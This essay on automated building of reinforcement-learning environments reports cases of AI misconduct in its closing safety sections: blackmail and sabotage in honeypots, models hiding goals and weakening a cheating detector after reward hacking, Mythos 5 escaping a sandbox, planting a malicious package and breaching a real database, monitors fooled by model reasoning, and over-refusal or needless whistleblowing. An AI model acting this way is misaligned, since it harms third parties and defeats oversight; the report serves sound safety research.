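Automation has also made it harder for buyers to tell what they are getting. A researcher at a newer laboratory told Barber and Denain that it was difficult to make sure contractors weren't simply using language models. Huxiu describes an extreme case in China in which an order worth 5 million yuan passed through a chain of subcontractors, and the people at the end received only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. In such orders, the first 5% of the data might be careful work and the rest filler. Chinese developers now test each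 supplier's data by training with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help.

Mechanize estimates that a buyer also spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, so buyers have good reason to be strict about quality.

### Why some work moves in-house

One founder told Barber and Denain that developers were doing substantially more of this work themselves. This lets them avoid paying a supplier's margin and keep their training priorities secret. They may also know more than any supplier about some subjects, such as AI research. OpenAI is building its own team to recruit and manage experts, and xAI has hired its own AI tutors since it began.

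A breach at Mercor in March 2026 shows why secrecy matters. Hackers took about four terabytes of data, and according to Lazarus, the stolen records revealed how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta organises its reinforcement learning. Foody said afterwards that every leading laboratory had expanded its business with Mercor. But Meta suspended its work with Mercor and hadn't resumed it by July, and Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, writes that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach.

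A developer can save only a limited amount by doing the work in-house. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as expert pay, was 33% in the second quarter of 2026. A developer that matched Mercor's direct costs would save at most about $660 on a $2,000 task, and would have to pay for its own recruiters, managers and software out of that. Foody also argues that a large supplier can spread its recruitment and software costs over many customers. Automating the expert's hours would save more than moving the work in-house.

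Developers can also work with the company that makes a product instead of buying a replica of it. Barber and Denain list OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe and Anthropic's with the biology software company Benchling, and think these companies probably help create environments or tasks. Other companies resist, such as Amazon, which blocks most AI agents from its site. A developer that wants to train a model on online shopping therefore has little choice but to use a replica.

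### Will automation squeeze the sellers?

The available prices don't show a fall. Interviewees in early 2026 said tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and a few months later Foody gave a wider range of $50 to $10,000. But these figures come from different people and cover different tasks, so they can't establish a trend. Typical tasks have probably also become harder. If so, a steady price would mean that tasks of the same difficulty had become cheaper.

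The case for a squeeze is strongest for website replicas and routine coding tasks. Environment companies have hired overseas programmers to copy sites such as DoorDash, and coding models can now do much of that work. Kourabi and Patel expect the leading developers to be running systems like SWE-smith and SWE-rebench on their own code. A start-up with two customers has little bargaining power, particularly if Anthropic is deliberately cultivating competing suppliers and requires them all to use specific technical frameworks. Even Mercor depends on a few developers for most of its revenue.

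Demand, however, keeps moving to work that is harder to automate. Most agents today train on tasks that would take a person under ten hours, but Foody expects developers to want tasks of 100 or even 1,000 hours. He also expects more environments with simulated colleagues, since few existing tests involve working with other people. Each profession needs its own software, documents and standards, and the United States alone has more than 800 occupations. Demand could therefore grow even if the cost of each task fell sharply.

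Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier, and its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures suggest that customers have not forced prices down so far. But Mercor is among the largest firms in the business, so its results are weak evidence about the small companies that copy websites.

Paid experts may have more to lose than the sellers. If people are useful mainly where they can still judge work better than the model, fewer will qualify as models improve, although those who do may earn more. Mercor has told investors to expect a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, which it attributes to growth and a changing mix of business. At the 2030 margin, outside experts would receive at most 44% of its revenue, down from about two-thirds today.

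## How much does automated construction add to general capability?

Automation can improve a model's general ability by lowering the price of tasks, supplying more tasks of more kinds, and matching tasks to what the model is ready to learn. The price saving is the easiest to calculate, but it is probably the least important for long tasks, because training on a long task can cost more than buying it. For the same reason, cheaper tasks would hurt sellers more than they would help developers.

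### What cheaper tasks save

Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which is what customers then paid for output from xAI's Grok 4:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

They also assume that a developer uses each task five times across experiments and final training runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

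At that rate, a task that costs $200 to buy costs $2,600 in all, and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. If a model could produce either task for $20, the total would fall to $2,420, saving 7% on the first and 45% on the second. The same budget would then cover 1.07 to 1.8 times as many tasks, which is useful but wouldn't transform what a developer can train.

The $2,400 may be too high. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year, and Erdil and colleagues put the average for leading developers' tasks at the time at around 100,000, which gives $480 for five uses. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a rougher estimate of $10 to $1,000 in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). The saving depends heavily on which figure is right:

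| Computing per task | Saving if a $200 task falls to $20 | Saving if a $2,000 task falls to $20 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 86% | 99% |
| $480 | 26% | 80% |
| $1,000 | 15% | 66% |
| $2,400 | 7% | 45% |

The price of a task therefore matters most for short tasks. Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that attempts were growing about fivefold in length each year. If that continued for another year, compute would cost $12,000 per task, and getting a $2,000 task for free would cut the total cost by only 14%.

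The calculation also assumes that the $20 task is as good as the one it replaces. With $2,400 of computing per task, a $20 task is better value than a $2,000 one only if the model learns at least 55% as much from it, and better value than a $200 one only if the model learns at least 93% as much. Mechanize's main argument against cheap tasks is that a poor task wastes far more in computing than it saves in price.

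A developer can test tasks before training on them, but testing costs money too. An attempt that uses 500,000 tokens costs $7.50, so eight cost $60. In SWE-growth, only about a fifth of the groups of attempts at machine-planted bugs gave any training signal. If one generated task in five were usable, at $80 per generated task, each usable one would cost $400, and a $200 task that already suited the model would be cheaper.

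Computing costs also limit how many tasks a developer can use. Greenblatt calculated that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each. If training on each environment took $2,400 of computing, the total would be $24 billion, more than the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on all its research computing in 2026.

### More problems or more kinds of problem?

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether variety helps even when a model already has unlimited problems to practise on. They built 400 environments by hand, each a program that generates endless problems of one kind and checks the answers. In one the model sorts a list, in another it solves a Sudoku, and in another it finds a function from its derivative. The model has to work out each answer without running code.

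The team set aside 50 environments for testing and trained four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. Each larger collection included the smaller ones, and the training set-up stayed the same. For all four models, accuracy on the 50 unseen environments improved as the collection grew. A single sorting environment can produce as many problems as needed, so the improvement must have come from the added variety.

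Results were still improving at 256 environments. But each step multiplied the number of environments by 4 or 16, so even equal gains at every step would mean that each added environment contributed less than the one before.

Returns flattened when a model kept practising on the same problems. Zeng and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on 136,000 problems for more than 20,000 GPU-hours, until it almost stopped improving. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on those problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by 0.5 points, while about 1,100 GPU-hours on all 400 RLVE environments raised it by 3.4 points.

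This comparison somewhat favors RLVE, because any new material might have helped a model that had little left to learn from its old problems. A second comparison avoids this bias by starting with a model that had not yet been trained in reasoning with reinforcement learning. Training on RLVE beat training for the same number of steps on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems that cost roughly $138,000 to build, by around two points.

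Szot and colleagues' scaling study, described earlier, points the same way for tool use.

### How far the skills carry over

The trained models improved on benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic that don't resemble RLVE's puzzles. The second model outperformed the one trained on DeepMath most clearly in coding and logic, while the two scored about the same on AIME, the mathematics competition.

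Other experiments found transfer to tasks less like the training material. Training on CodeGym's contest problems improved a model's performance on customer-service tasks, and Absolute Zero's practice on code improved performance in mathematics. The gains are usually largest on tasks similar to the training material, though, as they were for SPADE's largest model.

Targeted training still beats general training for a particular job, as TRACE's lead over Agent World Model on τ²-bench showed. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the tasks in a collection should build on common skills, so adding unrelated environments may not be the best way to get variety.

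Nearly all this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Leading models are much larger and have already trained on far more varied material, so new environments could add less to them. But larger models gained more than smaller ones in both Absolute Zero and SPADE.

People designed RLVE's environments, so its results show the effect of varied environments but not whether models can build them. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading models build the environments, but the instructions were often ambiguous, the problem generators didn't reliably produce valid and varied problems, and the graders couldn't handle the range of answers. The models also struggled to invent problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, which takes expert knowledge.

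By 2026, SPADE's machine-written games outperformed RLVE's hand-built environments, but only when the designer kept responding to the model during training. A fixed pool of games that the untrained model had written in advance did worse than RLVE.

### What a better match adds

The potential gain from matching tasks to the model is larger than the gain from lower prices. A pass-or-fail result can carry at most

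−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information, where *p* is the pass rate. That is one bit at a pass rate of 50% but only 0.14 bits at 2%, so an attempt at a well-matched task can carry seven times as much information for the same computing.

RLVE directly tested the value of matching difficulty to the model's ability. Each environment has a range of difficulty levels, set for example by the length of the list to sort. Training begins at the lowest level, and once the model gets at least 90% of attempts right at the current highest level, the software adds a harder one. It also drops the easiest levels as the range grows.

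With a fixed range of easy problems, the model mastered them all and the share of useful problems fell to zero. With a very wide fixed range, most problems were unsuitable and the model learned more slowly. When the team trained on 256 environments together, the highest level reached by step 400 varied from 0 to 12. A fixed range from 0 to 20 covered all those levels but consistently performed worse than the adaptive method.

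Automation can tune hundreds of environments during a training run, which would be hard to do by hand. A varied stock of bought tasks can only partly replace this tuning. One person told Barber and Denain that a buyer might want some tasks with a pass rate of 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, so that harder tasks become learnable as the model improves.

More training signal doesn't guarantee a proportionate gain in ability. Choosing tasks by difficulty added only a little in Envs-FORGE and almost nothing in Meta's self-play experiment. The evidence for matching task difficulty to the model's ability is strongest where a program can control difficulty precisely, as in RLVE, and weaker for realistic software tasks.

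### Would better environments cause a sudden jump?

Mechanize argues that rich and varied environments could give reinforcement learning the breadth it has lacked. Its essay *Sweatshop Data Is Over* (2025) compares GPT-3, an early language model, with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero took more computing power to train but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could translate, write essays and write code. Mechanize attributes the difference mainly to the training data.

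The comparison is a good argument for variety, but GPT-3 learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, whereas most environments have to be built. Mechanize proposes spending more on each task. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task. They also expected developers to move away from procedurally generated tasks, which a program produces from a template, and towards tasks made individually by full-time experts. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it would benefit if buyers agreed.

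The price forecast was partly right, since a few thousand dollars is within Mercor's range but more than most tasks cost in early 2026. There is less evidence of the predicted move away from automation, since Cursor is using more synthetic tasks and SWE-Universe's automatically built collection is large.

RLVE falls between the two sides. Its problems come from procedural generators, which Mechanize expected to be a poor use of computing, but experts put a lot of work into designing each generator, which can then produce an unlimited number of problems. Quality may therefore depend more on the effort put into each kind of task than on the effort put into each individual task.

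Greenblatt accepts that better environments matter but doubts that they would cause a jump in progress. Others had suggested to him that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments, so progress would speed up sharply once they had good ones. He replied in the September 2025 post that better environments had probably driven much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. If so, the trend already included their effect, and companies would need further improvements just to stay on it.

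One objection is that companies had only recently begun to invest in the quality of environments. Greenblatt answered that they would divert the extra effort from other work that was almost as productive. He allowed that environments might be a much better use of resources than anything else, but saw little public evidence for it.

Greenblatt also considered whether models would soon cross a threshold and build good environments themselves. He expected a gradual effect, because models could help people build mediocre environments well before they could build excellent ones alone. As a rough guess, engineers take a few days to build a high-quality new class of environments. A model might therefore need to complete 24-hour tasks with 80% reliability, which he expected in about three years.

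One commenter on the post suggested that the gains might still be ahead. Other companies had needed two years or more to catch up with OpenAI's first chatbots, so developers might not learn to do reinforcement learning well until 2026 or 2027. The commenter also thought that developers could already automate most of the work of turning existing tool servers into environments, but didn't expect this to improve capabilities much.

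### The speed-up of 2026

Progress at Anthropic accelerated. When the company released its Mythos model, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, partly because an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the result. METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

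METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, which rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times.

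METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025.

These findings count against Greenblatt's expectation of steady progress, at least for Anthropic. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would make nearly two years of progress in one year, so by October 2026 it might have covered about two of the three years in his estimate. This comparison is loose because a benchmark index doesn't measure the length of tasks a model can complete reliably.

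METR's report doesn't show whether environments caused the acceleration. It gives no figures for individual stages of training, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. On METR's central figures, progress sped up by 0.9 times the old pace, and AI's help accounted for 80% of that increase, or about 0.7 times the old pace. Environment building could account for some of AI's contribution, along with writing other code, running experiments and analysing results, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much.

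METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex real-world work. Automatic graders reward performance on the same kind of task the index measures, so better environments could raise the index faster than they raise general ability.

### How much of the work does Claude lead?

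Anthropic publishes a more direct measure of automation. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) defines these terms on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, the model does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. At level 5, "autonomous", it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective.

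The 26% covers research and development as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much environment building Claude leads. Epoch AI's list of more than 60 tasks is organised by the steps of a research project. Epoch considered sorting the tasks by stage of training, but some, such as writing experiment code, would have appeared in several stages. Environment building would be similarly hard to isolate because it involves programming, running software and judging results.

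AI's share of the work can also differ from its share of the progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents made individual researchers a little more than twice as productive. If environments behave like code, having eight times as many would make progress much less than eight times as fast.

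### Can better models keep building better environments?

A model that builds better environments could help train a better model, which could then build even better environments. This loop is one possible route to *recursive self-improvement*, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people. Anthropic says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable.

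The strength of such a loop depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose every gain leads to a further gain *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the total is

first gain / (1 − r)

The loop doubles the original gain if *r* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains keep adding up until something outside the loop stops them.

Small experiments suggest a value below 1. In SWE-growth, the gains from self-play soon levelled off. SPADE kept improving for longer but relied on outside documents. Neither experiment switched to a larger or better-designed model between rounds, as a leading developer would, so the loop inside a company could be stronger.

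Greenblatt thought the loop could make progress accelerate, but expected little of that acceleration to show up in overall AI progress. Greenblatt also suggested that advances in making training data will carry over to later models less well than other algorithmic advances. That seems likely for individual tasks, which become less useful as models improve, but a good method for generating tasks should stay useful for longer.

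Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this to mean that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. Three things could still slow the part of self-improvement that depends on reinforcement learning environments.

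Training a model in a better environment still takes many attempts, and therefore compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that a suitably hard task may take more than a million tokens per attempt, in which case a pass-or-fail score gives the model less than one bit of information per million tokens. *How well does RL scale* uses OpenAI's published results to derive a rule of thumb that raising a benchmark score from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

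The rule is based on the generation of models between o1 and GPT-5, and better environments could improve on it. In the RLVE experiment, new environments produced about seven times the gain with less than a third of the additional computing. Even so, a developer would have to keep finding improvements of that size to offset longer attempts.

**Checking.** Generating environments faster may simply move the delay to the people who review them. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the constraint as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

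1 / (1 − f + f / s)

If checking takes a fifth of the time needed to produce an environment, a model that did everything else instantly could raise output at most fivefold unless checking also became faster.

Environment companies already struggle to maintain quality at scale. One founder told Barber and Denain that this was the main bottleneck, and that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Automatic tests don't remove the need for judgement. METR found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the recent AI-written repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. A model trained on such tests may keep improving its score without producing more code that people want to use.

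**Tasks without clear answers.** Zeng and colleagues consider controlling difficulty an open problem in subjects such as creative writing and in-depth research, where no program can check the answer. Coding has a milder version of the problem. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests even though some are better designed.

AI research includes many decisions of this kind, such as whether a promising training method deserves a much larger run. The right answer may become clear only after weeks of expensive computing, so a developer can't cheaply turn the decision into thousands of practice tasks. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

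## Can the same methods train safe behaviour?

Developers can generate situations that test honesty, restraint or respect for instructions much as they generate airline bookings and supplier tables. Training on such situations has sharply reduced misconduct in tests. Whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar situations depends on what the training data teaches, and this carry-over is hard to measure because models often detect that they are being tested.

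### From a written behaviour to a scored transcript

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an open-source tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a behaviour that a researcher has described in writing. Suppose the researcher wants to know how often a model hides its own mistakes. Bloom works in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and any example transcripts, then writes a fuller account of what the behaviour looks like and why it matters.
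2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios, each with a user, a setting and an opportunity for the behaviour. In one, a bookkeeping assistant might delete the wrong invoices after an unclear instruction, and the manager might then ask whether everything went smoothly.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the manager and makes up whatever the bookkeeping tools return, while the model under test does the job. The conversation continues until the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
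4. **Judgment.** A judge model reads the transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour is present, from 1 to 10.

Bloom's main result is the share of attempts that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage. Designing and generating the tests took them only a few days.

To check the judge, the researchers had people score 40 transcripts by hand. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, the rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86, and agreement was best at the two ends of the scale. They also gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one.

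The result still depends on which model plays the user. When GPT-5 played the user for a model instructed to grow steadily more enthusiastic, the average scores of the altered and ordinary models differed by only about one point. The difference was about six points when other models played the user. A low score can therefore mean that the model playing the user didn't create a real temptation.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is better suited to finding problems that nobody has described yet. A researcher writes a short *seed instruction*, such as to test whether a model would blackmail someone to protect its goals. An auditor model then plans the scenario, plays everyone in it and invents tools. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge scores the transcript on several scales, including deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).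 The first trial ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Anthropic has since combined the two tools and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds AI evaluations.

In both tools, a language model makes up the results of tool calls, and inconsistencies in those results can reveal that the situation is a test.

### What changes when the score becomes a reward

A test's scores only need to be reasonably accurate on average. If a judge misreads a few transcripts at random, the comparison between two models hardly changes. But training acts on every score, and GRPO can turn a trivial difference between scores into a strong training signal.

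Suppose a judge scores eight attempts at the bookkeeping scenario, and the developer rewards low scores. Seven attempts get a 1, and one gets a 10 for a blatant lie. The lie's advantage is about −2.65. If the eighth attempt is instead harmless but gets a 2 because of random variation in the judge's scoring, its advantage is also about −2.65, because GRPO divides each score's distance from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation. GRPO would therefore discourage the harmless answer as strongly as the lie.

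Judges differ in how often they produce such noise. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times, Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied considerably. A developer could average several judgments or count only scores above a threshold.

With a threshold, though, all the attempts in most groups soon get the same score. If a model misbehaves in 1% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight contain any misconduct. The remaining misconduct may be the most serious, but ordinary sampling provides almost no training against it. Developers therefore need new scenarios in which the current model still sometimes misbehaves, just as they need harder coding tasks.

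A reward for avoiding harm can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *PolicyAlign* (2026) reports training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on a written safety policy. Ordinary GRPO cut the model's average unsafe score on four tests from 19.3 to 5.6, but it also lowered the model's score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 92.0 to 79.4. The paper's method cut the unsafe score to 4.7 and lowered the XSTest score only to 90.0. Safety training therefore need not reduce helpfulness as much as GRPO did here, but developers have to measure both.

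### OpenAI and Apollo's anti-scheming training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They tried to reduce *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They wrote a short set of principles, including avoiding covert actions and reporting conflicts to people, and trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about these principles before acting.

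The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that differed from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, which suggests that the training carried over well to new environments.

However, a few serious failures remained, and the models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be an alignment test. The researchers found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of a test than when they were not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, but the researchers couldn't determine how much.

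### Teaching good conduct or teaching the reasons for it

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of generated training data. They measured misconduct with three *honeypots*, fictional situations that tempt an AI agent to do something seriously wrong, in this case to blackmail an engineer, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

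The team tried the obvious remedy of training the model on similar situations. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and the team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training Sonnet 4 to imitate those transcripts reduced misconduct only to 15%.

The team then generated the responses again with an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics, openness and human authority, and removed the instruction before training. In the new transcripts, the model still left the bait alone but was more likely to explain why. Training on these transcripts cut misconduct to about 3%.

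In a third dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI itself is not tempted. For example, the user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. Claude drafted and improved each question, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have.

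| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on the best honeypot data, with 1/28 as much text. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice showed the least misconduct overall, whereas honeypot training did little to improve behaviour outside the honeypots.

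The same thing happened with a released model. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on generated honeypots, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very unlike those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

The team also had a model write documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these before the usual conversation data reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many concerned ordinary difficult conversations.

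Most of these experiments used imitation, which is quicker to test than reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same situations, but give no separate figures for it.

They do describe one reinforcement learning experiment on variety. The original environments were conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. The team kept the requests but added tools and more complicated background instructions. The tools were useless for the task, and a person was always present, so the environments still looked quite unlike the honeypots. Adding these modified environments to the training mix still made behaviour on the honeypots improve slightly but significantly faster. Varied environments therefore seem to help with safe behaviour, as they did with reasoning puzzles in RLVE.

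The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through further reinforcement learning, and the models kept improving. But that training used environments that reward harmless behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about whether the benefits would last through months of training on coding tasks, where the grader checks only whether the tests pass.

### When a model designs the safety training

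A model can also choose the training method. Anthropic had Claude search for ways to fix ten kinds of failure in small models, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. Claude read the literature, proposed data and methods, trained the small model, tested it and tried again. A second agent checked each plan, and Claude wasn't allowed to train the small model to copy Claude's behaviour.

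Anthropic found that Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude hadn't seen, in Petri's scenarios, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours Claude because the researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals. The result is therefore better evidence that easily repeated trials help than that Claude has better judgement.

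In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Its best solution used just over 2,000 examples, which Sonnet 5 built from simple templates or public data.

These results are impressive for so little data. But Claude had benchmarks to aim for, which it wouldn't have for a failure that nobody has measured. Anthropic also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. When it searched about 1,600 transcripts of Claude's research, it found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%).

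### Do the gains hold outside the laboratory?

Claude Mythos 5 is a discouraging case. During a cybersecurity exercise, the model was supposed to find a secret on a fictional company's machine without internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Anthropic says it saw no sign of misconduct this severe in its tests before release.

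Anthropic later built simulations of the incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. In other tasks, which a model couldn't finish without leaving its sealed environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Better training environments may explain part of this improvement. In a separate experiment, Anthropic added more alignment environments to reinforcement learning and found less *biased reasoning*, a tendency to interpret evidence to justify continuing the task, on a test kept out of training. But Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour. The rates are also probably higher than in normal use, because the auditor in these simulations actively encourages misconduct.

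Other frontier models still fail in new situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulated cases in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data.

### How cheating in coding tasks spread to other conduct

Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* showed that faulty coding environments can undo some of the effect that generated safety scenarios have on a model's behaviour.

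The researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests. One trick is to end the program early with a success code, so the grader records a pass although no test has run. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to such tricks. Nobody trained or told the model to do anything harmful outside these tasks.

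The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, its behaviour worsened on every test of wider misconduct. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning included a plan to hide them and appear aligned.

The researchers also asked the model to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, and it deliberately weakened the tool in 12% of attempts. This is especially worrying for a developer that uses models to build graders, because a model that has learned to cheat could help later models cheat too.

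After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues later traced a similar failure in Claude 4, whose safety training contained almost no tool use.

Three changes worked better:

- **Preventing the cheating.** If the model never learned to exploit the graders, the wider misconduct didn't appear.
- **Making safety training more varied.** Adding situations that looked more like agents' work reduced misconduct in those settings.
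- **Giving permission.** The researchers told the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. Wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

The researchers call the third method *inoculation prompting*. They argue that a model normally associates cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding cheating also strengthens that other behaviour, and that giving the model permission to cheat breaks the association. Anthropic already uses this method when it trains Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The method limits the damage from loopholes that developers miss, but it doesn't teach the model to do the intended work.

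One reservation about the 2025 study is that the researchers had supplied the tricks. Anthropic has since trained an Opus-sized model at much larger scale on 80 production environments with known loopholes. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model never made unauthorised attacks before this training, but afterwards it stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader to satisfy, so an ordinary audit could easily miss the problem.

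Anthropic tested this model in a simplified simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. Fixing a coding grader is therefore safety work as well as quality control, particularly on hard tasks, where a large share of the rewards can come from exploits.

### Restraint can look like inattention

A transcript without misconduct is ambiguous, because the model may have resisted the temptation or failed to notice it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that some models failed to notice opportunities for misconduct after Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic by introducing those opportunities later and surrounding them with routine material. Rewarding a model that didn't notice the opportunity would not teach it restraint.

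One solution is to compare pairs of scenarios that differ in a single fact. Anthropic did something similar with another of its incidents, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The researchers inserted clues into the transcript and let the model continue. The model still accessed the company's system in about 67% of reruns when a public record showed that the company was real, but in none when a note from the operator indicated that the access was unauthorised.

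Paired scenarios can also catch excessive action. In Petri's first trial, some models tried to report their employers to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seemed to react to a familiar kind of story without working out whether anyone would be hurt. A developer could train on harmful and harmless versions of a scenario and reward action only where it was justified, so a model that was always cautious would score poorly.

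Rare misconduct is still hard to rule out. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent attempts, its true rate of misconduct could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Estimating much lower rates takes thousands of attempts, which automation makes easier to run.

### A judge can accept a bad excuse

A judge that reads the model's reasoning can be misled by it. Throughout the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors, which look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning, on the transcript. The monitors missed the incident because they accepted the model's explanation. They caught the other incidents Anthropic tested them on.

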